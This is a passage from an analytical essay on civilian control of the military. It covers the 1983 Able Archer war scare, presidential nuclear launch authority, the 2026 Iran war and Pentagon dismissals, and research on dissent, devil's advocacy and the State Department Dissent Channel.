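Perroots told Minter that the activity was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether they should increase "real force generation", which meant preparing actual aircraft for combat. Perroots answered that they would watch the situation carefully, but there was not enough evidence to justify an increase. Waiting left Minter free to order an alert later, though it could have left American aircraft unprepared if the Soviets had really been about to attack.

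In a later reply to the memorandum, included in the State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021), an official from the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis and another from the National Warning Staff referred to Minter's "discretionary authority to increase the alert posture of his force". Civilian control therefore did little to restrain him at this point. The president could have countermanded an alert, but only if he knew of the problem, and Jones and colleagues report that his daily intelligence brief did not mention Able Archer or the Soviet reaction during the exercise.

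### What he learned afterwards

A second report reached Perroots in December. It described an alert from 2 to 11 November in the Soviet 4th Air Army, in Poland. The head of the Soviet air forces had ordered the alert, which involved all of the air army's units and included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The National Security Agency had not been able to supply this information at the time because of its source. Perroots thought the two reports together made "a much more ominous picture".

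He also learned that Soviet air units facing central Europe had secretly stopped flying. Nobody noticed, because the pause began on a Wednesday night and ran into a weekend and then the 7 November holiday for the Russian Revolution. American analysts raised a single warning indicator on about the 9th, a week into the pause, when photographs showed fully armed fighters on alert at an East German base. Perroots later suggested moving the exercise away from the holiday.

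The most worrying information came from Gordievsky, who defected in 1985. According to Perroots, Gordievsky reported that Moscow's analysts expected the West to attack from a stage of readiness called State Orange. American forces were simulating State Orange when Perroots spoke to Minter, and bases including Ramstein were practising how to prepare combat aircraft. A real alert would have added actual armed aircraft to the simulated alert. If he had known all this, Perroots wrote, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given."

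### A good decision for the wrong reasons

The advisory board called Perroots's advice "fortuitous, if ill-informed". It thought the officers in charge had reduced the danger by doing nothing, but had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them that Soviet thinking about an American attack might have changed. According to the two officials who replied to his memorandum, Perroots also believed he had judged correctly "but for the wrong reasons".

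Perroots held back partly because he had not seen the most alarming report, so the episode is poor evidence that the American alert system worked. If the warning system had been faster and more complete, he might have recommended an alert, and Minter might have ordered one, unless the information came with an explanation of why the Soviets were preparing. Better information might have had the opposite effect during the Cuban missile crisis, when proof that Soviet warheads had arrived might have strengthened McNamara's case against an air strike.

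Leaving the decision to Minter made restraint possible but did not make it likely. According to the CIA reply, Perroots worried that another officer in his position might recommend a precautionary alert, with "serious escalatory consequences". A rule requiring Minter to match a Soviet alert would have been worse, because he could not have waited. If he had been required to ask Washington first, the decision would have involved people who had more of the intercepts. But most analysts there did not believe that the Soviets feared an attack, so they might have seen little risk in an American alert.

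The board recommended that analysts change their estimates to set out each plausible explanation of an adversary's behaviour, with its probability and the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. In this case, the Soviets might have been spreading propaganda, exaggerating the threat because of a power struggle in the Kremlin, or genuinely afraid of a first strike. If an analyst thought there was only a 10% chance that the fear was genuine, and the estimate gave only the most likely explanation, the president would read that the Soviets were not afraid. Under the board's method, he would also read that this conclusion had a 10% chance of being wrong, and that such a mistake could lead to nuclear war.

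The board said it was not asking for more dissenting opinions, and it warned against treating an estimate as the product of a "governmental debating society". Its method could have helped Perroots only if someone had used it in an estimate written before November 1983 and sent that estimate to commanders in Europe. The first national estimate on the subject appeared in May 1984.

### How the memorandum reopened the question

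That estimate and another in August 1984 found no genuine Soviet fear of imminent conflict. Perroots had spent the six months after the exercise trying to persuade colleagues to take the alert more seriously. He raised it at a conference of senior military intelligence officers and, in his words, "buttonholed a lot of people". From 1985 he ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, but the official view changed slowly. In 1988 analysts acknowledged that some Soviet leaders had seen an increased threat of war, but they did so in an annex that, according to Jones and colleagues, was not intended for policymakers.

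He wrote the memorandum shortly before retiring and sent it to the director of central intelligence and the advisory board, among others. The CIA accepted his complaints about warning in Europe but replied that nothing he had raised changed the broader judgements. The board was less satisfied and spent a year on its own inquiry, reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews. It acknowledged that it would probably never have studied the war scare without him.

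Perroots could reopen the question because he knew whom to write to and was senior enough that they would read what he wrote. A junior analyst with the same doubts would have found this much harder. The inquiry came more than five years after the exercise, too late to affect any decision during the war scare.

### How dangerous was it?

The board concluded that in 1983 the United States may have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". Jones and colleagues, who published the board's report, list more of the Soviet reaction: over 36 intelligence flights, helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and a halt to other flying from 4 to 10 November. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and thought that at least some forces were preparing "to preempt or counterattack" a NATO strike. The two differ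 greatly, because a force preparing to counterattack is dangerous only if its commanders come to believe that an attack has begun.

Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the May 1984 estimate, thought the intelligence agencies knew Soviet military procedures well enough to recognise real preparations for war, and that the Soviets were "just rattling their pots and pans". He argued in the estimate that if Moscow had expected an attack, it would have alerted much more than selected air units. The board objected that the estimate never specified what defensive preparations the agencies would expect to see. Perroots thought the claim that the agencies would have detected a real alert might be "whistling through the graveyard". His doubt was reasonable, since the agencies had just missed a week-long halt in flying.

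Miles argues instead, from Soviet and East European records and interviews, that the Soviets did not truly expect an attack. The first Politburo meeting after the exercise, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business, whereas it had held an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner was shot down. Gen. Geli Batenin of the Soviet General Staff recalled that the Soviets monitored NATO's nuclear release communications and believed they would recognise a real order. Miles says the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise turned to nuclear use. He adds that Soviet commanders who truly expected an attack would not have so readily accepted a watch officer's dismissal of a false missile warning that September.

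This is strong evidence that Soviet leaders did not consider a first strike. It is weaker evidence about the air force commanders who ordered the alert. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, and retired officials may not have wanted to admit to panic. Miles also cites the East German defence minister's calm briefing on the exercise, but the minister gave it in September, before the alert. The dates given by the board and Perroots also do not quite fit an alert that ended on the 9th.

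In *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021), Miles replied to the newly published memorandum. He correctly argued that mounting jamming pods on aircraft does not prove that crews loaded nuclear weapons, but he did not address the December report on the air army in Poland. He also attributed Perroots's change of mind to Gordievsky's revelations, but by Perroots's own account, the December report had alarmed him well before Gordievsky's information reached him.

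Gordon Barrass, who studied the subject closely as a member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, accepts that many Soviet people were frightened. But he argues that the leaders and the General Staff did not expect a first strike during Able Archer, because they thought one would begin with Pershing II missiles, and the first of these became operational only in December. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) reprints his exchange of letters with Nate Jones, then at the National Security Archive. Jones cited British documents that describe an "unprecedented Soviet reaction" and show Margaret Thatcher asking ministers how to remove the danger of a Soviet miscalculation. Barrass doubted that the papers that were still secret would support Jones.

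Both sides of the debate can quote Rainer Rupp, who spied for East Germany inside NATO headquarters. He reported at the time that NATO was not preparing for war, but in 2015 he said that the Soviets had been "completely convinced" that the exercise was cover for a real strike. Barrass reasonably gives less weight to the later remark.

Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, thought the Soviets might not have expected an imminent attack but did believe the situation was very dangerous, according to a passage quoted by the National Security Archive. The historian Sean Maloney suggests that accidents and incidents in Soviet nuclear forces over the next two years may have been a greater threat than Able Archer.

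The evidence best fits a serious but limited precaution by Soviet air forces, with no decision in Moscow to strike first. Most of the debate is about what the Soviets believed at the time, but Perroots was asking what they would have done if the Americans had matched their alert. Batenin's account suggests they would have waited for a release order, so an American alert would probably not have led straight to war. It would still have given frightened Soviet commanders a reason to raise their readiness again.

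Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, largely accepts Miles's account but questions how much Able Archer can reveal about nuclear stability, because a routine exercise may have been a weak test of it. He also points out that a mistaken belief can have real effects. A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them nobody intended to attack them. Reagan's former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later insisted that Reagan had planned to improve relations anyway.

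### The missing pages

The State Department published the text of Perroots's memorandum in its official history in February 2021 but no longer includes it. After publication, the National Security Archive asked the CIA for a copy of the original and sued when the agency refused. Judge James Boasberg ruled that the CIA did not have to release it, because the agency "was not properly involved in the document's disclosure". A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 2024.

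The whole volume had disappeared from the department's website in 2022. It returned in January 2025 without the 15 pages that contained the memorandum, the CIA reply and McFarlane's recollections, according to Jones's *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*. The department said that two courts had upheld withholding the information and that the law did not require it to announce the change. But the lawsuit concerned one original document, not the other records, and the appeals court did not address removing text already in print, the Archive reported in November 2025. Jones, by then at the Washington Post, and a colleague compared the other volumes online with saved copies and found no similar deletions.

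The Archive has put the missing pages back online, including the CIA officials' statement that Minter had discretion over the alert.

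## What does civilian control prevent, and what does it leave open?

Truman and Kennedy could refuse generals who wanted a wider war because the decision belonged to the president. But in November 1983 Gen. Billy Minter could have raised his force's alert without asking a civilian. Scholars disagree about how civilians should use their authority, and three well-known accounts have different implications for hawkish advice.

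### Three accounts of control

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington argued that civilians should set policy aims and leave military affairs to officers, who in return should stay out of politics. He thought professional soldiers were pessimists who often wanted more weapons but seldom wanted war. If he was right, a leader who respects officers' expertise should rarely hear them argue for starting a war.

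It is hard to decide which questions are military. MacArthur saw the air bases in Manchuria as targets in a war he was already fighting, whereas Truman saw bombing them as a decision to fight China. Huntington's division also gives officers the most freedom once a war has begun, and Richard Betts found that this is when they wanted more force than civilians did.

Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) compares civilians to an employer who cannot watch everything the staff do. Officers can comply, or they can "shirk" by leaking, delaying or exaggerating what an option they dislike would require. Which they choose depends on how much they disagree with civilians and whether they expect to be caught and punished. MacArthur's behaviour fits this well. After nobody punished his first breaches of the order to clear his statements, he defied it more boldly. If Feaver is right, hawkish officers will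 push hardest against a leader they expect to let them get away with it. He also holds that civilians have a "right to be wrong", so officers should warn them but not block them.

Eliot Cohen argued in *Supreme Command* (2002) that civilian leaders should question officers closely, even about military details, in a blunt conversation where the civilian has the last word. Kennedy did this when he questioned Gen. Walter Sweeney about a proposed air strike on Cuba. On this view, a leader defeats hawkish advice by finding its weak points. But Cohen based his argument on four wartime leaders (Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion), and close questioning could also push a cautious general to fight. Lincoln removed Gen. George McClellan largely because McClellan was too slow to attack.

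### Who may use nuclear weapons

Civilian control is most elaborate for nuclear weapons. In 1948 the secretary of the army, Kenneth Royall, asked who would order their use and suggested that the Joint Chiefs might. The resulting policy paper, NSC-30, left the decision to the president. Wellerstein traces presidential control to the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when Truman ordered the military to drop no more atomic bombs. The president's sole authority thus began as a way to stop the armed forces from using them.

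In June 1952, the National Security Council's *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952) listed the officials whose views a president would want "at minimum" before using atomic weapons: the Joint Chiefs, the secretaries of defense and state, and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission.

Any recommendation to use atomic weapons would start with the Joint Chiefs or go to them first. They would explain their reasons and how they meant to use the weapons. The president would then meet with them and the three civilians before making a final decision. "Time permitting", he would consult congressional leaders before the decision was carried out. After a surprise attack on the United States, he would strike back at once and consult Congress as soon as he could.

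The drafters hoped that most of this would happen early, while tensions were rising, so that nobody had to improvise "in the midst of inevitable confusion". They doubted the question could arise unless the Joint Chiefs first thought atomic weapons were militarily desirable. They therefore designed the procedure for generals bringing a proposal to a president, and gave none of his advisers a veto. The committee approved the conclusions and an official sent them to Truman in October, but it is unclear whether he adopted them.

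Civilian custody could not enforce the president's decision for much longer. Truman released nine bombs to the air force in 1951, and by the end of the decade the military held most of the stockpile. Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to reach him. In 1960 members of Congress touring bases in Europe found American bombs on allied aircraft. Little more than an American sentry stood in the way of an allied pilot taking off with one.

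Engineers offered a coded lock, called a permissive action link, as a replacement for custody. It blocks a weapon's arming system until someone enters a code, which higher command can withhold. A crew can then keep a weapon ready without being able to detonate it. Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe in June 1962. Four months later, he worried that Jupiter crews in Turkey might fire without his permission. Some officers feared that a lock might fail or a code arrive too late, and the navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the air force kept the code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years, which the air force denies.

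Today the president can order a nuclear launch without the agreement of military advisers or Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). The service explains in a later version that the president can ask senior officers for advice, but they must pass on the order and carry it out if the president decides to go ahead. A military aide stays close to the president with a briefcase of attack options. The president uses codes on a card to prove his or her identity to the Pentagon, but the codes don't test the decision itself.

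Officers may refuse an illegal order. Gen. John Hyten, then head of the command responsible for nuclear forces, said in 2017 that he would tell a president if an order was illegal. But a missile crew that receives a properly coded order has almost no way to judge whether it is lawful, so a legal objection would have to come from the few people who speak to the president first.

### A hawkish leader has the same power

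All these arrangements help prevent escalation when the civilian is more cautious than the officers. A coded lock, for example, can stop a pilot or a general from starting a nuclear war, but it cannot stop the president. If the president wants to attack and the generals do not, the rules of civilian control oblige the generals to carry out the attack.

Defenders of civilian control can accept this. Rasmussen and Kwan (2026), in *Who Checks the President?*, argue that elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public should check contentious policies, not the military. An army that could veto a war it thought unwise could also veto a peace settlement, and voters could not remove it. The objection still matters to anyone who hopes civilian control will prevent wars, because a leader's own wish for war is one of the most common causes of war.

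### What Trump heard before attacking Iran

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Five days earlier, the Washington Post published *Trump’s top general foresees acute risks in an attack on Iran*, which reported on a White House meeting held the week before with Trump, Vice President Vance, Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. According to people familiar with the discussions, Gen. Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned Trump there that munitions shortages and a lack of allied support would add significant risk. One person said that in separate Pentagon meetings Caine had raised the scale and complexity of a campaign and the possibility of American casualties.

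An analyst told the Post that the United States made only several hundred a year of each of the two main interceptors that protect its troops from ballistic missiles. A senior Gulf official said Arab countries had refused to let American forces attack Iran from their bases. The Wall Street Journal also reported warnings from Caine and other Pentagon officials about casualties and depleted air defences, according to AFP's *Top US military officer warns of Iran strike risks* (2026).

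None of these reports shows that Caine advised against the war. One of the Post's sources said Caine would support whatever Trump decided and did not want to seem to rule out any option. His office said he gives civilian leaders a range of military options and their risks, in confidence. Raw Story's *Trump blanked clear warnings from military brass in rush to war* summarizes a later New York Times account in which Caine set out the risks but offered "no opinion", and Vance opposed the war. The Post's sources contradicted Trump's claim that Caine expected an easy victory.

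The evidence is much thinner than for 1950 or 1962, since no minutes or recordings are public and most of the sources are anonymous. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Should Take the U.S. Military’s Warning on Iran Seriously* interprets the burst of stories as a concerted attempt by the military to air its concerns before Trump gave the order. If so, the sources had a reason to make the warnings sound stronger than they were. Feaver would count such leaks as a form of shirking.

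By August Caine was privately looking for an "off-ramp" from the war, and CNN reported that he was less direct with Trump than with other senior officials. One source said he was "pulling punches" (O'Neill, 2026, *When Staying in the Room Stops Being Enough*). This doesn't show what Caine said in February, but it is another reason not to assume that Trump heard everything Caine told others.

The Iran case therefore supports the objection to civilian control, though less clearly than if Caine had opposed the attack. Trump heard about serious risks, and no rule required him to resolve them before attacking. But Caine apparently made no recommendation for him to overrule, whereas Kennedy did overrule the Joint Chiefs. If the accounts are right, Caine did roughly what Huntington would ask of an officer, describing the military risks and leaving the choice to the president.

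Cohen's standard is more demanding because the leader has to ask questions. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Questions Should Leaders Ask Before Going to War?*, James Lindsay discusses seven questions Cohen now recommends, including who the enemy is, what it wants, and what the theory of victory is. Lindsay argues that the Trump administration "never fully vetted the war it was launching", and that staff often decline to challenge their boss. He wrote this seven months into a war that had gone badly, and hindsight makes the missing questions easier to see. Before the war, the office of Trump's press secretary had said that Trump listened to a "host of opinions". Still, an adviser who describes risks without giving an opinion is most useful to a president who will question him about them.

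### Choosing who gives the advice

Civilian control also lets a leader replace advisers. Trump fired Caine's predecessor, Gen. CQ Brown, in February 2025, about 16 months into a four-year term. Hegseth called Brown "not the right man for the moment" and said a president deserves to pick his own team (Cook, *Hegseth fires top military planner*, 2026; AP, *Hegseth says he fired the top military lawyers*, 2025). Caine was a retired general who had never held any of the posts the law requires of a chairman, but the president can waive that requirement.

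Hegseth also fired the top lawyers of the army and the air force, and sought a replacement for the navy's, who had already retired. These lawyers advise commanders on whether orders are legal, and illegality is the main ground on which an officer may refuse an order. Hegseth told reporters that he did not want them to pose "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief", according to *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025). He also said he wanted lawyers who "give sound constitutional advice", in an interview quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* Caine's own legal adviser, Brig. Gen. Eric Widmar, announced in July 2026 that he was retiring nearly a year early. He told Rutledge that he was leaving for personal reasons (*Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*, 2026).

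More than two dozen top officers had been dismissed under Hegseth by September 2026, according to a Washington Post count cited in Axios' *Pentagon turmoil deepens as Hegseth consolidates control* (2026). Only two of the service chiefs he inherited remained, the heads of the Marine Corps and the Space Force. In October he removed Lt. Gen. Brett Sylvia, the Joint Chiefs' head of strategy and planning, while the administration was considering whether to resume attacks on Iran. An anonymous source told ABC News that the reason was a lack of confidence. Hegseth is also cutting the number of generals and admirals by a fifth, which he calls "long overdue".

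The dismissal most closely linked to unwelcome advice came before the war, in August 2025, when Hegseth removed Lt. Gen. Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency had cast doubt on Trump's claim that American strikes that June had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Star Tribune's *Hegseth is purging military leaders with little explanation*. Axios' *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth* (2026) notes that the Pentagon never gave an official reason for the dismissal.

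There is no public evidence that Trump or Hegseth dismissed any of these officers for advising against the 2026 war. Hegseth removed the army's chief of staff, Gen. Randy George, five weeks into the war and gave no reason. Two officials blamed tensions between Hegseth and the civilian secretary of the army, according to The News' *Unusually broad shake-up hits US military leadership under Trump*.

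Dismissals can still affect advice from officers who keep their jobs. According to AP, Pentagon leaders in recent decades routinely explained why they had fired a senior officer. Truman's generals knew that MacArthur had lost his command for taking a policy dispute to the public, so they could go on disagreeing in private. An officer who sees a colleague dismissed without explanation has to guess what is safe to say. Feaver (2026) writes in *What Will Hegseth's "State of the Force" Reprise Reveal?* that officers' silence during political speeches may show that they are following the norm of staying out of politics, or that they fear leaders who readily fire subordinates. Caine gave his warnings in February, a year after the first dismissals, so fear had not silenced him, although it might help explain his caution with Trump.

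The White House also reduced the staff who prepare decisions. In May 2025 it announced that it would cut the National Security Council's staff of about 350 roughly in half and move the others to other government jobs. Rubio told Axios that this "right-sizing" matched the council's original purpose and the president's vision. Another official called the council "the ultimate Deep State". Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, had complained that the council was too large and had too many holdovers trying to direct policy. He proposed a policy staff of 60, the number he said Eisenhower had (Bowman and Ordoñez, 2025, *Trump shrinks National Security Council in major foreign policy shakeup*).

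O'Brien has a point, because a large staff can slow decisions without improving them. But Eisenhower combined his small staff with an unusually formal system of meetings. Ynet's *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting, describes a council that had fewer experts on Iran policy and also bypassed structured planning between departments. The loss of planning probably matters more than the number of staff, since it removes the occasions when other departments would normally object. That loss would also help a cautious president withdraw from a war over his advisers' objections.

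### Would a second signature help?

Critics of sole authority want to make it harder for a president to order a nuclear first strike, while leaving the president free to decline one without anyone's approval. Bills introduced in Congress in 2016 and 2017, the subject of a Congressional Research Service memorandum, would forbid a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised such a strike. In 2018, Betts and the lawyer Matthew Waxman suggested a quicker check, in which the secretary of defense would certify that an order for first use was valid and the attorney general would certify that it was legal.

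The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* describes the president's sole authority over nuclear use as largely a policy tradition, although many people trace it to the constitutional role of commander in chief. A president might therefore be able to adopt a consent rule without Congress, but the same president or a successor could drop it. If Congress imposed one, a president might argue that it was unconstitutional.

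The main argument against requiring a second signature is that it would weaken deterrence. The United States has long kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first to defend allies it might not be able to protect otherwise. In 1962 Kennedy thought this might be his only remaining choice if the Soviets took West Berlin. Such a threat works only if an adversary believes the president might carry it out. If a cabinet member could refuse, the adversary might gamble on a refusal, and allies might doubt the American promise to defend them. An enemy could also try to prevent a launch by killing the second official or cutting off communications.

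This reply is stronger against requiring a vote in Congress, which would be slow and public, than against requiring a cabinet member's consent. The proposals cover only first use, so a president could still retaliate alone. A crisis like the one over Berlin would probably build over days, leaving time to get a signature, and an adversary could not count on an official chosen by the president to refuse.

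The United States has been bound by a stricter rule before. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, it and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. In July 1945 Britain agreed to its use against Japan, and the rule lapsed in January 1948. The need for British consent did not restrain the United States in 1945, because both governments wanted to use the bomb.

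A president can also dismiss an official who refuses. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned rather than comply, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line fired the prosecutor that evening. A consent rule would give the most protection against a sudden order from an angry or confused president, who would have to find a willing official within minutes. It would protect less against a president who had planned a first strike for months and could appoint a willing official beforehand.

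## Do dissent channels and appointed critics change decisions?

If the law required an official's signature on a president's nuclear order, that official could stop the order by refusing to sign. Most proposals for improving advice would give officials only a better chance to argue. Many of them draw on two works from 1972, one by a psychologist who thought advisers agreed too easily and one by a political scientist who thought they argued on unequal terms.

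### Groupthink and multiple advocacy

In *Victims of Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis described how members of a close-knit group can care more about agreeing than about judging the alternatives realistically. They keep their doubts to themselves, take each other's silence for consent and shield the leader from awkward information. One of his cases was the Bay of Pigs. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, opposed the landing in memos to President Kennedy but said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy took him aside and told him the president had made up his mind and Schlesinger should not push the matter further.

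Janis wanted leaders to hide their own preference at the start, ask every member for objections and assign separate groups to the same question. He also suggested appointing a devil's advocate at each meeting and, after a decision, gathering once more to bring out any remaining doubts.

Janis's evidence for groupthink was weaker than the theory's fame suggests. He mostly chose decisions that had ended badly, comparing them with two successes, the Cuban missile crisis and the Marshall Plan. Later experiments did not consistently find that close-knit groups make worse decisions. Schlesinger's case also involved power, since the man who told him to stop objecting was the president's brother.

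Alexander George thought an adviser could speak freely and still lose because a rival had more staff, better information or more influence. His remedy, multiple advocacy, is a structured debate in front of the leader between advisers who really disagree. The advocates need roughly comparable resources, including expertise and bargaining skill. A neutral manager, normally the national security adviser, must oversee the debate and strengthen the weaker side. The leader must also allow enough time for the debate. The rival papers that Kennedy's advisers wrote in October 1962 came close to multiple advocacy.

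The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders objects that both theories neglect politics. In *No Substitute for Experience* (Saunders, 2017), she argues that the balance George wanted is often unrealistic, and that a leader who knows little about foreign policy will struggle to supervise experienced advisers. She compares the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003 because many of the same officials advised on both. The first President Bush had long foreign policy experience and could tell what was missing from a proposal. In her account, his son's inexperience made the advisers' biases worse. The wars also differed in other ways, most obviously in that the second came after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But her argument identifies a limit of George's design, which is that a good manager can arrange a debate that the president doesn't know how to use.

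### Assigned and sincere critics in experiments

A single dissenter can make other people much less likely to go along with a majority. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The participants went along with the actors in about 37% of the trials. When one other person gave the right answer, they went along only about a quarter as often. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth says that even a mistaken challenge to a majority "liberates people".

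A leader cannot count on having a sincere dissenter, so management researchers have tested substitutes. Besides the devil's advocate, they have tried dialectical inquiry, in which someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the group debates both. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk) summarizes this research as showing that groups using either technique performed better than groups that received expert advice without any conflict.

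Nemeth tested whether an assigned critic works as well as a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which people decided how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant saw arguments presented as coming from three other people, though the researchers had written them in advance. Two always agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for a high award, sometimes out of apparent conviction and sometimes because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere and assigned critics used identical arguments, so any difference in their effect had to come from what participants believed about the critic.

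The devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of further support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate and measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. Participants knew that one advocate held the assigned view and that another did not, and they were told nothing about the third's beliefs. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. The most surprising result is for the first advocate, who believed the argument but had less effect because everyone knew it was assigned. Nemeth's explanation is that people can't properly argue with someone playing a role.

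People used to making decisions at work respond similarly. In an experiment with 201 employees and managers, three-person groups in which one member really disagreed were less one-sided in their search for information than groups that used a devil's advocate, partly because the disagreement made them less confident.

These findings are compatible with Schwenk's because he compared assigned criticism with no criticism, while Nemeth compared it with sincere dissent. A devil's advocate is probably better than nothing when advisers all agree, but may also reassure them that they have considered the other side. Sincere disagreement has limits too, since Kertzer and colleagues found that diverse groups were about as prone to hawkish biases as homogeneous ones. Participants in these experiments also didn't risk their careers by disagreeing, as real advisers might.

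### How a dissent cable travels

The State Department gave its staff a formal right to dissent in February 1971. The year before, a group of diplomats had signed a letter against the invasion of Cambodia, and President Nixon had phoned a senior official to demand that the department fire them, which it did not do. According to Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel*, the 1971 rule let officers disagree "without fear of pressure or penalty" but did not say who had to read their dissents. An association of younger officers, the Open Forum, objected to the procedures that followed because nobody had to act on a dissent. In April 1972 the department created the Dissent Channel and put its Policy Planning Staff in charge.

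The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) describes the channel's purpose as ensuring "serious, high-level review and response". An employee sends a cable or memo to the Policy Planning Staff, which normally passes it to the secretary of state, the deputy secretary, the under secretary for political affairs and the chair of the Open Forum. The employee can ask for wider or narrower circulation. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), the staff had two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 working days to give a substantive reply.

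Thirty working days is six weeks, more than three times as long as the Cuban missile crisis. Dissent messages also go no higher than the secretary of state. Members of the Joint Chiefs have a much stronger right, because their objections go to the president. The Dissent Channel is therefore better suited to a policy that lasts for months than to an order a president may give within hours.

Dissenters do not always want restraint. Berndt and Holzer note that some dissenters argue that a policy is too weak. In 2016, 51 officials used the channel to urge military strikes on the Syrian government, but President Obama chose restraint and did not order them.

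The telegram often considered the first dissent message came in April 1971 from Dhaka, then the capital of East Pakistan, where Pakistan's army was killing civilians to suppress a movement for autonomy. Archer Blood, who headed the American consulate, let members of his staff send it and added that he supported their views. They condemned their government's silence and wanted it to press Pakistan to stop the killing. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, were using Pakistan's president as a secret go-between with China and did not want to offend him. They kept to their policy, and Blood soon lost his post. The telegram won support inside the State Department, but the dissenters did not know the main reason for the policy they opposed.

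The department received almost nine messages a year on average between 1972 and 2017, with a peak of 33 in 1977, and had 404 in its retired files when Berndt and Holzer wrote. Berndt, a historian at the department, and Holzer, who used to oversee the channel, say that messages have led to policy reviews and changed timetables. They accept that strong dissents may not have changed policy at the time, but think some influenced how leaders later saw the same problem. Outsiders can't easily check this because the department keeps the messages secret. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2011) argues that the Nixon administration distorted the channel from the start by presenting it to the public as a way for ordinary diplomats to influence policy.

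### The channel in 2025 and 2026

The State Department manual still includes the dissent channel and exempts views that employees send through it from the review that applies to their public statements.

In March 2025, diplomats and aid officials sent the best-documented recent dissent cable, opposing the dismantling of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. The administration dismantled the agency anyway. The Foreign Service Journal's *Defending Development* (2026) names ten of the cable's writers, who won an award for constructive dissent. One of them, Andrea Capellán, told The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that the secretary of state had publicly denied the cable existed. Another, Eric Burkett, was proud of the attempt "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been". The magazine credits the cable with prompting inquiries in Congress, but that effect came from outside the channel,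 which the department designed to keep disagreement internal.

Dissent at the State Department has also become riskier, because employees who suspect retaliation now have less chance of an independent ruling. The administration has limited the power of the department's appeals board to challenge dismissals and other punishments, asserting that the secretary of state has the final say (Heckman, 2026, *State Department appeals board, now with limited authority, gains new members*).

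Some diplomats say they have already become more careful. The American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, surveyed its active members in August and September 2026 and received 1,061 replies. In its report, *Trust is Gone* (2026), some respondents said that reports from abroad had to reflect Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. People with complaints may have been more likely to reply, and the union is in dispute with the administration. Tommy Pigott, a department spokesperson, has said that Secretary Marco Rubio values candid views. But Curlee (2026) argues in *The Censorship Machine* that public retaliation has taught national security staff in general to stay silent. If they are right, the damage starts well before anyone writes a dissent cable, because a secretary who receives only agreeable reports has little reason to question a policy.

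### An office that has to disagree

After the October 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a small permanent department to argue against its own analysts' conclusions. Before the war, it had believed that Egypt would not attack until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and it had explained away the signs of an attack. Israelis call the department *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase that roughly means "the opposite is more likely". Its officers can send their papers directly to the country's main decision-makers, so the analysts they criticise cannot block the papers.

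CIA director William Colby proposed a devil's advocate for American intelligence after the October 1973 war, but *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* describes how the initiative failed.

Israel's office did not prevent a second surprise. According to Israeli press reports, its head questioned the prevailing belief that Hamas was deterred and warned in September 2023 that a confrontation might be near. Hamas attacked on 7 October. The public accounts don't give enough detail to establish how specific these warnings were or how seriously ministers and generals took them.

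A sincere dissenter fared no better. The New York Times reported that in July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched a captured plan for a mass attack, and that a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Official critics have an additional problem because they must challenge the main view even when it is right, and readers who have seen many of their papers may stop treating the next one as new information.

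### Vietnam, 1965

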